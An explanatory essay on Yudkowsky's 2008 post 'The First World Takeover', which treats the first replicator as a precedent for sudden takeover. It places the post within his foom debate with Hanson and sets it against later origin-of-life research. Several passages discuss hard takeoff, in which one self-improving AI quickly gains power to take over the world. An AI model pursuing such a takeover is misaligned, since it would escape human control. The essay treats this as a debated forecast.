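# Yudkowsky's "The First World Takeover": the origin of life as an optimization process

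## June to 18 November 2008: the disagreement that led to the post

*The First World Takeover* is a short essay on the origin of life that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 19 November 2008. Yudkowsky argued that for the universe's first nine billion years, nothing built on earlier success. Stars formed and burned out, and a long-lived star did nothing to make the next one last longer. Then, somewhere, a molecule began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of these altered molecules copied themselves better than the original, which started a search for better designs that has continued ever since. From then on, the future of the universe depended on a handful of atoms and hardly at all on the rock and water around them. Yudkowsky called such an event a world takeover.

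The essay was part of a long argument about AI, although it does not mention AI. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist who worked on how to make a very capable AI "friendly", meaning that its goals would be good for people. His opponent, Robin Hanson, was an economist at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. They shared the blog and argued on it from June to December 2008, according to Hanson (2011), *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later reprinted the posts as the chapters of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

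In "Setting the Stage", posted the day before Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson listed the points on which they seemed to agree: machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They differed modestly about the route. Hanson expected the first success to come from whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the result as a program, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from software that people write directly. They disagreed much more about what both came to call "foom", or hard takeoff, in which one AI rapidly rises from minor importance to having enough power to take over the world. Hanson put the probability of this at less than 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. When a reader asked about the coming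 century, Yudkowsky said more than 70%. These numbers are loose because neither man had specified how sudden the rise had to be, but no choice of definition would close a gap that wide.

Yudkowsky disclaimed credit for the idea. The mathematician I. J. Good had already proposed an "intelligence explosion", in which a smart mind makes itself smarter and then uses the added intelligence to do so again. Hanson replied that he knew of the earlier versions and found them hand-wavy compared with the detail economists expect in an argument about growth.

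### Hanson's outside view

Hanson had set out his own method on 20 June, in *Outside View of Singularity*. He took the terms "inside view" and "outside view" from work by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo on forecasting. People who take the inside view of a project work through its plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events, while those who take the outside view set these details aside and look at how similar projects turned out. Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a coming "singularity" (a sharp break with past trends) took the inside view, although errors accumulate quickly when people reason about details. He also expected the reply that this case was exceptional, and in a passage preserved in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he compared it to the belief that the old rules did not apply to the dotcom economy.

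Hanson's class of similar cases was what he called growth modes, long periods of steady growth that each end in a rare jump to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four such jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He had described an earlier version of this scheme before 2008 in his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*.

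Hanson gave the arithmetic that same June in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Over some 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast. Under industry, world output doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as under farming. If the next jump were of the same order, Hanson estimated, the economy would soon double every week to every month. (A 15-year doubling time would give three weeks to three months, but his shorter range fits the six-year doubling time that he thought, in the earlier essay, industry was still heading toward.) The hunting economy had doubled nine times before its mode ended and the farming economy seven times, while industry had already doubled ten times, so on that count a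 jump was overdue. If the better comparison was the growth of animal brains, which doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, the jump would come around 2075.

This is a short series to extrapolate from. Hanson himself called the jumps before farming very speculative, so only two jumps have usable figures. He wrote that expecting every pattern to continue would be foolish, but he thought ignoring the patterns was about as foolish.

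Hanson, too, expected an abrupt jump in growth. His forecast of an economy that doubles every month was more extreme than most people would have accepted in 2008 or would accept now. But he denied that one small project could capture the jump. He reasoned as an economist that most gains are small and come from the many people who build and use a thing, that a better part improves the whole only a little, and that larger systems improve more smoothly. When he and Yudkowsky debated in person at a private event in 2011, Hanson framed the question the same way, as whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs.

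### Yudkowsky's history of optimization

Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", which appears in the book as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Hanson had counted people and output, but Yudkowsky wanted to count the production of improbable designs.

Yudkowsky's basic term is the optimization process, a process that reliably hits very small targets in a large search space, which is the set of all possible designs or outcomes. If a car's parts were rearranged at random, almost none of the possible arrangements would carry anyone anywhere, let alone as well as the original. A working car is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, and the power of an optimization process is its ability to make such things probable. His two examples were natural selection, which favours whatever copies itself efficiently, and human thought, which has more varied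 aims. He granted that neither pursues its targets consistently and that the description is an approximation.

He then distinguished the object level (the things being improved, such as a butterfly or a cat) from the meta level (the process that improves them). In nature before humans, the object level was far more intricate than the meta level. A cat's anatomy is complex, but the procedure that produced it is roughly to mutate, recombine and reproduce. Brains did not change this for hundreds of millions of years. A cat learns during its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. Human brains were the first that could both design almost anything and pass on the results through language and writing. A programmer can build a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon,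 while natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything.

Yudkowsky argued that the meta level hardly changed through all of this. Genes do not usually improve natural selection. There are few exceptions (he named cells, DNA and sexual recombination), and biologists organise the history of life around them. Writing and science have changed how people think, but they run on the same brain that the first farmers had. He thought they contributed little compared with the brain itself, since a chimpanzee could not understand the experimental method even if someone explained it. He compared the whole record to a jumper who leaps from island to island in the search space. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the jumper makes faster and faster progress with the same legs.

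An AI that could rewrite its own program would be a case of recursion, in which an optimization process improves itself, so that its products speed up its later work. Such an AI could optimize every part of itself, and Yudkowsky wrote that this "breaks with the entire past since the first replicator". A replicator is any pattern that causes copies of itself to be made. Five months before "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky was already treating the first replicator as the start of the only history he thought comparable.

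Yudkowsky later illustrated the mechanism with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), the distance grows exponentially. The labourer has no new source of strength, but the distance covered feeds back into the speed. Yudkowsky did not claim that every self-modifying program would behave like this. Below some threshold of ability, an AI could not improve itself, and the curve would stay flat.

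The obvious worry is that returns might diminish, with each further step in intelligence taking exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky answered that selection pressure on the ancestors of humans had been roughly constant, and the later steps toward a human brain did not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones. That is real evidence, but it covers only the range from ape to human, and the difficulty could still rise steeply beyond that. He conceded in the same post that he was reasoning by analogy and that such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

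Yudkowsky thought they were enough to show that Hanson had drawn the wrong graph. Hanson plotted products against time, but Yudkowsky wanted to plot optimization power going in against optimized products coming out, because the input had been nearly constant so far and would not be in a self-rewriting AI. He could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years if the next great invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he saw no reason for growth to keep to one-month doublings if it were a self-improving AI. A single forecast for both would therefore have to be too fast for the drugs and too slow for the AI.

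Hanson replied the same day, in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He contrasted the long-tested tools of social science with what he called an untested theory. He also checked that theory against the fossil record, without much success, and observed that Yudkowsky had not yet said what it implied about inequality, meaning how unevenly the gains from a jump would be distributed. This last complaint was fair, because nearly all of the June post is about how fast a self-improving AI would progress. Yudkowsky gave only half a sentence to whether the AI would need anyone else's cooperation, and he marked that as a separate topic.

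### UberTool, Engelbart and the weak inside view

Hanson came back to the inequality in November. On the 12th he described UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools help to improve one another and which keeps its improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build ever better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. On the 15th Hanson concluded that good tools take a few key insights and then thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should be expected to do better. Yudkowsky replied by asking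 what distinguished Engelbart from "the two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred", and added that he did not mean farming or industry.

Hanson referred him to the June discussion and the next day posted "Friendliness Factors", a list of conditions that determine how far the best competitor outruns the rest. The gap widens when earlier wins make later ones easier, and narrows when information leaks, since rivals copy what works. Hanson remarked there that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information had become so much leakier. So three days before Yudkowsky's essay, he had granted that the contest at the origin of life had a single winner, but he doubted that there would be another in an age of copying and shared standards. Yudkowsky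 accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought that recursivity, together with the way each gain helps to win the next, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term.

By now Hanson and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about how to forecast as much as about AI. At a meeting in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his view of optimization ought to yield numbers. He explained why on 18 November in *The Weak Inside View*, which distinguishes three kinds of problem. Some have parts that behave with such precise regularity that one can calculate a result nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. He called this the strong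 inside view. The outside view does better on problems that have many causally similar precedents and about which people are habitually too optimistic. The third kind is new, with different causes from those that produced the record. Past cases cannot guide a forecaster here, because people will only argue about which ones count as similar. The forecaster is left with the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support is lopsided.

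His test case was Moore's law, the trend in which computing power for a given price doubles about every eighteen months. In 2008 he accepted extending the trend to 2015, but not past the arrival of machines much smarter than people, because it had been produced by human engineers whose thinking speed had stayed the same. He expected progress to speed up if better minds running a million times faster replaced those engineers, but he declined to guess by how much. More generally, he thought it was a mistake to assume that a pattern in results will continue after whatever produces them changes.

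One reader defended the plain extrapolation. He pointed out that computers already help to design computers, and that each generation of chips needs more of that help just to keep the same doubling time, because the problems get harder. People who had bet against the curve, he added, had been proved wrong. Yudkowsky answered that, on this assumption, chips would be only a hundred times faster after ten years, even though minds running at a million times human speed would have had ten million years of thought in which to design them. The reader was right that progress gets harder, as chip design shows. But the old pace would continue only if the added difficulty cancelled a millionfold speedup almost exactly, and he gave no reason to think that likely. A second reader objected that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether he should pretend to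 know when an AI would begin to improve itself.

He also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes broke off. Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half, or "one or two bits of surprise", where each bit is a halving of the probability. He thought it was time for Yudkowsky to present the analysis that led him to expect a single machine to suddenly become able to take over the world. In the post, Yudkowsky had wondered whether a trend had ever pointed one way and reasoning about causes the other, and could not think of a case. The next day he offered the first replicator as an example.

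## 19 November 2008: how the first replicator took over the world

Yudkowsky opened the essay by saying he wanted to check whether he and Hanson disagreed about the past before they discussed the future, because a disagreement about the past might be easier to settle. He then went through the history of the universe, describing what there was to see at each stage and why.

In Yudkowsky's account, how common a thing was before life depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. There were many stars because stars last. Each new star was a fresh draw from the same distribution, a process he called blind search. In cumulative search, by contrast, each step starts from what earlier steps found. He named the period without cumulative search the Age of Boredom. He guessed that someone stranded on a desert island would stay entertained longer with the cells and biochemistry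 of one butterfly than with all the astrophysics in the visible universe.

### Forty bits and a thousand bits

Yudkowsky compared a butterfly with a star using a unit he had defined in October, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If all possible outcomes are ranked by how well they meet some criterion, and p is the fraction that do at least as well as the actual outcome, then the result has log₂(1/p) bits of optimization. A result that one random try in 1,024 would match has ten bits. The criterion is essential because any sequence of thirty coin flips has less than one chance in a billion of occurring, but it is evidence of a mind at work only if there is some reason to think that a mind wanted that sequence. For replicators, the criterion is how well a pattern gets itself copied.

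Chance can reach any number of bits given enough tries. In *Worse Than Random*, posted eight days before the essay, Yudkowsky noted that 12 bits take about 4,096 tries and 100 bits about 10³⁰. Forty bits take 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, so an observer in the Age of Boredom would expect to look at about a trillion things before seeing one that good. A thousand bits would take about 10³⁰¹ tries. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had counted as a new try every second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 10⁹⁸, enough for some 325 bits. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that nobody should expect to find a thousand bits of functional complexity anywhere in such a universe.

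Readers had already complained that measuring optimization in bits leaves out how many trials a search took and what the space around the target looks like. One of them, Toby, compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so the solution has 9,999,999 bits of optimization, but a few lines of code will produce it. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so the solution has fewer bits, but it is much harder to produce. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see the pattern, and that a searcher limited to random guesses would find it harder than the second. The measure therefore describes how improbable a result is under blind search, but not how a searcher might reach it with less work. "The First World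 Takeover" is mostly about that difference in work.

### Copies and copying errors

Yudkowsky described two main ways the first copying might have begun. In the simpler one, a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, formed by pure accident after an unknown number of chances on an unknown number of planets. The strand was a few dozen units long. In the other, copying began with a catalytic hypercycle, a set of chemicals in which each makes the next more likely to form and the last makes the first more likely to form. RNA came later and packed the whole cycle into one molecule, which could both store information in its sequence and fold into shapes that speed up reactions. He also mentioned a crystal in clay. He did not choose among these possibilities, because he needed only a pattern that led to more of itself.

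Yudkowsky then asked why this mattered so much, since any mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies of the first replicator together. To show what copying alone achieves, he supposed that the replicator had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of forming and that it made 10¹⁰ copies of itself, though he did not know whether that was too many or too few for a tidal pool. The probability of finding the pattern by sampling at random from all planets with tidal pools would then rise from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. In bits, the replicator started out about 100 bits improbable, and making ten billion copies removed about 33 of those bits, leaving about 66.

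Yudkowsky thought the errors were vastly more important than the copies. Doubling the number of copies again adds one bit, but it only produces more of the same molecule. A copy with an error is a test of a neighbouring design, and whenever one is better, the search continues from there. Even a small advantage is enough. If one altered molecule multiplies 10% faster than the original in each round of copying, its copies will outnumber ten billion originals after about 240 rounds.

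An example that is not in the essay shows how much work this saves. A panel has 100 two-way switches and exactly one correct arrangement. Someone who sets all the switches at random and starts afresh after every failure will need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, attempts, which matches the improbability that Yudkowsky assumed for the first replicator. If a lamp shines a little brighter for each correct switch, the same person can flip the switches one at a time, undo each flip that dims the lamp, and reach the same 100-bit result in at most 100 tests.

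Flipping one switch at a time saves guesses only if the lamp shows partial progress. If it lit up only when all 100 switches were right, a person with 99 correct settings would have no sign of being close, and this method would be no better than guessing. Yudkowsky had stated the general condition in *Worse Than Random*: searching nearby works only if the neighbours of a good design are more likely to be good than designs picked at random. Even then, a search can stop too early, at a design that no single change improves. He wrote that species often get stuck in this way because evolution has no mind to notice that it keeps testing the same combinations. In *The First World Takeover*, he takes for granted that replicators meet the condition. Life is good evidence that they do, but not that other kinds of search would. The condition also explains why he treated the first replicator as a matter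 of luck, since a molecule that is halfway to copying itself leaves no copies.

### Search and production

Hanson's growth modes tracked population and output over time. Yudkowsky argued that such quantities are a by-product of the search, and he used two thought experiments to distinguish them from the search itself.

In the first, a small beeping device calculates how well a pattern would replicate, stores a number for how much attention the pattern deserves, and examines neighbouring patterns in proportion to that number. The device would discover the same designs as evolution while using almost no material. Evolution has to build the copies, and the number of copies serves as its score. Yudkowsky added that human brains routinely outthink the evolution of species that weigh a million times as much, as when a hunter with a gun faces a lion's paws.

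The second scenario starts when early replicators have produced a few tons of themselves. Someone deletes them all and puts in a few dozen cells from the future, perhaps some algae and bacteria, or even a tiny worm with 302 neurons. There is now far less life by mass, but the search has jumped ahead by billions of years, and a handful of doublings will restore the lost mass.

One reader pointed out that the worm would soon die, because it eats rotting plants and the thought experiment deletes them. (Yudkowsky had called it an earthworm, which the reprint in Hanson and Yudkowsky corrects to a roundworm.) The example still works without the worm, since algae need only light, water and minerals. But the objection shows that later designs often depend on surroundings that earlier life produced in bulk. The beeping device has a similar weakness, since it already contains information about how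 well each pattern would replicate. In evolution, that information comes from patterns living or dying, and another reader valued it as first-hand information about the world, which a model can only approximate. Yudkowsky granted that any search needs some matter and energy, and he was right that a cleverer searcher can learn the same thing from fewer trials. How many fewer depends on how much it can work out without trials, which the essay does not address.

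### In what sense it was a takeover

Yudkowsky called the first replicator's rise a takeover because he suspected, and thought Hanson did too, that life would eventually shape the distant stars as well. The stars' fate would then have depended on that one molecule and none of its neighbours. He used the word even though the replicator never held most of the Earth's matter and its descendants do not now. He attributed the replicator's influence to its having started a search, however slow and short-sighted, while nothing around it was searching.

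Yudkowsky noted that, strictly speaking, evolution took over the world rather than the first replicator. Everyone alive today descends from that replicator, but few copies of it remain because better ones displaced it. He also remarked that the question of sharing or trading improvements never came up, since the first replicator was surrounded by nonliving things like mountains and had nobody to trade with. This lack of trading partners is the part of the precedent that carries over least well to a new AI, which would start out among billions of people who already search, copy one another and trade.

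The larger claim is also partly a forecast. One reader objected that life had so far altered only the surface of one planet, and asked how it could shape a universe. Other readers replied that tools can be used to make stronger tools, and that a civilisation might one day put whole planets to use. That may well be right, but in 2008 any takeover beyond the Earth's surface was still a guess.

Yudkowsky ended by returning to the previous day's argument about forecasting. He called the first replicator the first "Black Swan", an event that could not have been predicted by extrapolating earlier trends. He imagined a disembodied spirit that had watched the universe from the start and knew two reasons why a thing might be common, that it forms easily or that it lasts. The spirit might have been delighted to discover a third reason, that a thing copies itself, but it would probably have expected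 the copies to fill the tidal pool and stop there. If told about squirrels, it would have objected, correctly, that such a pattern could never form by accident. To foresee squirrels, it would have had to work out in detail what happens when copies vary and the better ones spread.

Yudkowsky admitted that he probably would not have managed this himself. The case is therefore weaker than the one he had been looking for the day before, because although extrapolating the trend would have failed, he doubted that anyone reasoning about causes would have done better.

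### Objections from readers

Hanson commented that he disagreed with nothing important in the post, but other readers disagreed with a good deal of it. One denied that the universe before life contained no optimization, since lightning takes a short path to the ground, rain runs downhill to the sea, and a crack runs through the weakest part of a rock. The same examples appear in *Optimization in physics* (2013), a post on the blog of Tim Tyler, who also commented under Yudkowsky's essay. That post concedes that one could describe almost any physical system as optimizing for whatever it happens to do, so some rule is needed for what counts. Yudkowsky had proposed a rule in October 2008: talk of optimization is useful when nobody can predict the steps in between but a narrow final result is still predictable. If a coin always lands heads, it is enough to say so, and saying that the coin wants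 heads adds nothing.

Even without that rule, the examples barely weaken the main argument. Yudkowsky's phrase "no optimization whatsoever" was too strong, since a river does deepen its own channel. But that channel does not help a river on another continent, and lightning is no better at finding the ground than it was four billion years ago. Tyler (2014), in *Darwinian physics*, went further and argued that copying accurate enough for cumulative evolution is everywhere in simple physics, including lightning. He was disputing the view, which he traced to A. G. Cairns-Smith in 1982, that copying before life was too error-prone to preserve any improvement. If Tyler is right, the first replicator was not the first thing to copy itself well, though it was still the first whose copies led to anything like a butterfly.

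*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, a 2023 paper, separates life from what came before it less sharply than Yudkowsky did. It uses "functional information", a measure that the biologist Jack Szostak and his coworkers introduced. Like Yudkowsky's unit, it measures the bits of information needed for a system to perform some function to a given degree, but the function may be as simple as staying stable. A sand dune that withstands a wide range of disturbances has some functional information, and presumably so does a long-lived star. By this measure, the universe before life had a low but rising score, whereas Yudkowsky gave it almost none.

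Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, thought that the contrast with stars needed more rigour. He wrote that stars form gradually from existing matter, and that our galaxy too could be described as the result of a search through possible galaxies. Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in the essay. A long-lived star makes a planet more likely, and a planet makes a pool containing the ingredients of RNA more likely, so the universe was not quite drawing from the same distribution each time. But he argued that it lacked a step that finds something better by a fixed criterion, searches around it and repeats. Stars support his argument, because although later stars inherit material from earlier ones, this inheritance does not favour long-lived stars. Much of the material comes from massive stars that burn out quickly and explode, while the smallest and longest-lived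 stars have so far passed on next to nothing.

When LessWrong, which now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, reran *The First World Takeover* for discussion, a reader asked how many complete shocks an observer of the early universe would have had. No earlier trend pointed to stable atomic nuclei, chemistry, stars, galaxies or black holes. This is a good objection to calling life the first such break, but less of a problem for the lesson about forecasting, because physicists can now derive much of that sequence from its causes, and nobody could have predicted it by extending earlier trends.

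Yudkowsky also remarked in passing that the first replicator must have been very improbable, or the stars would teem with life. He was relying on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why so large a universe shows no sign of anyone else. A reader called Abigail replied that other life might exist undetected, or be unable to leave its own solar system. Another reader suggested that life might be common and intelligence rare. Both replies are sound, because an empty sky is evidence that at least one step between dead matter and a visible civilisation is improbable, but not that the improbable step is the first replicator. If replicators form easily, many may have started on many worlds, and the fate of the universe would depend much less on any one of them.

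Tyrrell McAllister made the most searching comment (*All of Tyrrell_McAllister2's Comments + Replies*). He did not see why Yudkowsky was dwelling on replicators. He read the essay as arguing that a change present models do not predict will probably come from some obscure local event and make most of what we now know about the world irrelevant. But that conclusion, he objected, holds only if the models fail to predict the change. A spirit watching the early universe had no idea that anything like life was coming, whereas Hanson expected an enormous change through brain emulation and had a model of how it would happen. If the model was any good, the analogy with the first replicator did not hold. Tyler answered that anyone considering a possible world takeover should obviously examine the earlier ones. McAllister accepted the surface analogy but said that it failed at a deeper level. A third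 reader guessed Yudkowsky would say that no earlier trend had involved minds that modify their own intelligence, and that this would change everything whether people programmed the first such mind or copied it from a brain. That is probably the best answer available, but it depends on what self-modification would do, and the first replicator provides no evidence about that.

One reader commented that he was still waiting to hear why AI would change the world soon and suddenly. Yudkowsky could not have shown this from evolution, which broke completely with everything before it but took about four billion years to get from the first replicator to people. For most of that time, life consisted of single cells. This was extraordinarily fast compared with blind chance but still very slow in years, and evolution could be slow because it had no competition. To argue for a rise that was sudden as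 well as total, Yudkowsky needed recursion, and by his own account in June, natural selection had hardly any.

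## 2009 to 2026: the precedent against later biology and the record of AI

Yudkowsky wrote that everything now alive descends from the first replicator, and he thought that replicator must have been very improbable. Biologists have since learned a good deal about both claims. Meanwhile, the development of AI has produced evidence on the question he wanted the precedent to help answer.

### One ancestor, many neighbours

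All known cells use nearly the same genetic code, build proteins with the same machinery and store energy in the same molecule. Biologists infer that these cells share an ancestor, called LUCA (the last universal common ancestor). In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (2024), Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues estimated that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago. They compared five pairs of genes that had already duplicated by LUCA's time. Both copies in a pair record the same later splits between species, so the team could use each fossil date twice, which narrowed the range to between 4.09 and 4.33 billion years ago.

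LUCA was far more complex than a first replicator. Moody and colleagues estimate that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, and a simple immune system, presumably against viruses. The total comes from a statistical model, and they could place only 399 gene families in LUCA with good confidence. LUCA probably lived among other microbes whose lines have since died out, so a single common ancestor does not imply a single origin. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites an older estimate that life could have started ten or more times and left one surviving line. In 2008 Yudkowsky allowed for "failed alternatives lost to history" but thought them unlikely.

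The biologist Carl Woese went further and doubted that there had been a single ancestor. He started from the genetic code, the table that matches each three-letter word of RNA to an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Any change to the table alters many proteins at once, so it should be nearly impossible to improve. Yet similar words tend to stand for chemically similar amino acids, which limits the damage from misreadings, and by one chemical measure only about one random code in a million limits it as well.

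Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Collective evolution and the genetic code*, proposed that early cells exchanged genes so freely that only the community as a whole had a line of descent. A cell could use another cell's gene only if both translated it in roughly the same way. In this model, larger groups with a shared code had access to more genetic innovations and could more easily push other groups out of their niches, so a common code would displace a rarer one even if the rarer one was better. Codes also grew more alike as cells adjusted to the genes they acquired, until only one code was left.

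Support for this comes mostly from simulations and traces of gene exchange in modern genomes. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, a 2017 review, calls the explanation compelling, and a 2018 simulation, *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells*, produced a regular and nearly universal code through exchange alone. But in a 2025 simulation, *The Role of Mutations, Addition of Amino Acids*, exchange between codes made them worse, so it is unsettled how much sharing improved the code.

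None of this undermines Yudkowsky's main claim, which compared life with nonlife, because nonliving things cannot acquire genes. It does weaken his image of the universe's whole destiny passing through "a single place and time and pattern". If Woese was right, a large community that pooled its inventions won, which is closer to how Hanson thinks growth works. But cells with a different genetic code did not benefit from the sharing. In the model, all cells inside the largest pool benefit and all those outside it are eventually displaced, so a total takeover can happen even when innovations leak between cells.

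### How improbable was the first replicator?

In his calculation about copying, Yudkowsky assumed a replicator with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, or about 100 bits. Laboratory work now gives some idea of how rare such molecules are. Until recently, the RNA molecules that could copy other RNA were about 150 to 300 units long, too long to have plausibly formed by chance, and none could make either itself or its complementary strand.

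Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found a much shorter polymerase ribozyme. They started with about 12 trillion random strands and, over 11 rounds, kept those that could join pieces of RNA along a template. They then mutated the survivors, ran seven more rounds and trimmed the best to 45 units. The result, QT45, works in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C.

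An RNA strand copies itself in two steps. It first makes a complementary strand, like a photographic negative, which then serves as the template for a new original. QT45 can do both, though so far only in separate reactions. In 72 days it made its complement with a yield of 0.24% and itself with a yield of 0.17%. For the second step, the researchers had to supply the right three-unit pieces and one ready-made six-unit piece. Under standard conditions, half of the QT45 molecules fall apart in about 117 days, so they decay much faster than they reproduce. *Brave new RNA world(s)*, a review from April 2026, describes such systems as still far from open-ended evolution.

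Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random strand in 10¹⁶ would fold into an enzyme of QT45's type, which is about 53 bits. Their small sample contained three unrelated enzymes that can copy RNA, so such enzymes may be much more common than that. These odds assume that strands of the right length already exist, and they count molecules that can copy RNA even if they can't keep themselves going, which is partly why they look far better than Yudkowsky's 100 bits. *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome*, published in August 2026, cautions that even 40 to 50 units may be too long to arise spontaneously. The same caution applies to its other candidate for the first useful RNA, an enzyme that makes the building blocks for more RNA while copying goes on without help.

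The QT45 experiments also bear on search, which Yudkowsky thought much more important than copying. The team tested every single-unit change to the molecule and nearly every pair of changes. Most were harmful, but a few appear to have improved it, so a search by small steps could make progress, though only along a few paths. Copying errors supply the variation for this search, but when they are too frequent, improvements are lost as fast as they arise. QT45 copies each unit with an accuracy of about 93 or 94%. In the team's model, fewer than 0.5% of a population would still be working copies at that rate, compared with about 12% at the 97.4% accuracy that another RNA enzyme has reached.

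A second line of evidence is how early life appeared. If LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, life began within about 300 million years of the collision that formed the Moon and would have sterilised the Earth. That is about a fifteenth of the time since the collision. But the early start could still be luck. If intelligence usually takes four billion years to evolve and a planet stays habitable for only five or six billion, intelligent observers will find that life on their planet began early, even if early starts are rare.

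Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allowed for this effect and calculated the minimum odds that life starts quickly on planets like the early Earth. They are 3 to 1 based on the oldest microfossils, 9 to 1 based on older carbon traces, and 13 to 1 based on the new date for LUCA. Only the last passes the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence, and the lower end of LUCA's date range is about as old as the carbon traces. Other researchers have used different formulas for this kind of inference. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) shows that two of these are compatible and differ only in which facts they treat as background and which as data.

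All of these calculations assume that life began on Earth. Hanson had commented under *The First World Takeover* that he thought life probably started before the Earth did. If so, the early date shows how soon life arrived here, but not how easily it forms.

### Was it the hard step?

Hanson's own work offers another way to locate the improbability. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, people should find themselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that on the rare planets where it evolves in time, it tends to appear late.

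Carter attributed this to "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. The chance of completing n of them within time t grows roughly as tⁿ, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Hanson and his co-authors, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), estimated that there were about three to nine hard steps. On this view, the origin of life may be one of several hard steps, or may not be hard at all.

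Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans, and people have called them improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once. But rivals may have died out without leaving a trace, or the first arrival may have taken the available space and kept later ones from getting started. Life can also destroy the conditions that produced it. Photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, and life probably could not begin in such air today. They also argue that evolution could not proceed until the environment was suitable. Humans need more than half of the present level of oxygen, which has been reliably available for only about the last 9% of the Earth's history. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

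Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated when the paper came out in February 2025. He granted that any one of these steps might have waited for the right conditions. But he thought the paper failed to explain why we see no alien civilizations, and why the gaps between the steps are similar to one another and to the roughly one billion years Earth has left. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) also raises the absence of visible aliens, and calls rare intelligence the simplest explanation for it. Both points are reasons to believe in some hard steps, but neither shows that the first replicator was one of them.

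If the right explanation is that first arrivals shut out later ones, life began with a takeover in a stronger sense than Yudkowsky claimed, because there were potential competitors and they lost. But the particular molecule would then matter less, because another would probably have taken its place before long if it had never formed.

### The two positions after 2008

Yudkowsky returned to the evolutionary argument in a 2013 technical report. He now framed the question in terms of returns, meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to build a better mind. He kept his argument that later gains in intelligence among human ancestors had not needed exponentially more time than earlier ones. He conceded that nobody had worked out the shape of these returns, and proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in so that people could use the historical record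 to rule some curves out.

In published discussions in 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning (training large networks of simple units on data) had generalized earlier than the view he had argued to Hanson implied. On that view, an AI would become broadly capable in large part by improving itself. But companies were selling broadly capable systems before any system could do much to improve itself, which gave other people time to copy them and adapt, as Hanson would have expected. A rapid rise could still begin later, from a higher starting point.

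Hanson's views changed less. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he still reasoned from long-run growth trends and doubted that one AI would suddenly outgrow everyone else. But he does expect the next great transition to be quick. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* he wrote that if our descendants ever spread visibly through space, they will probably begin in far less than a million years, which is very short compared with the gaps between earlier transitions.

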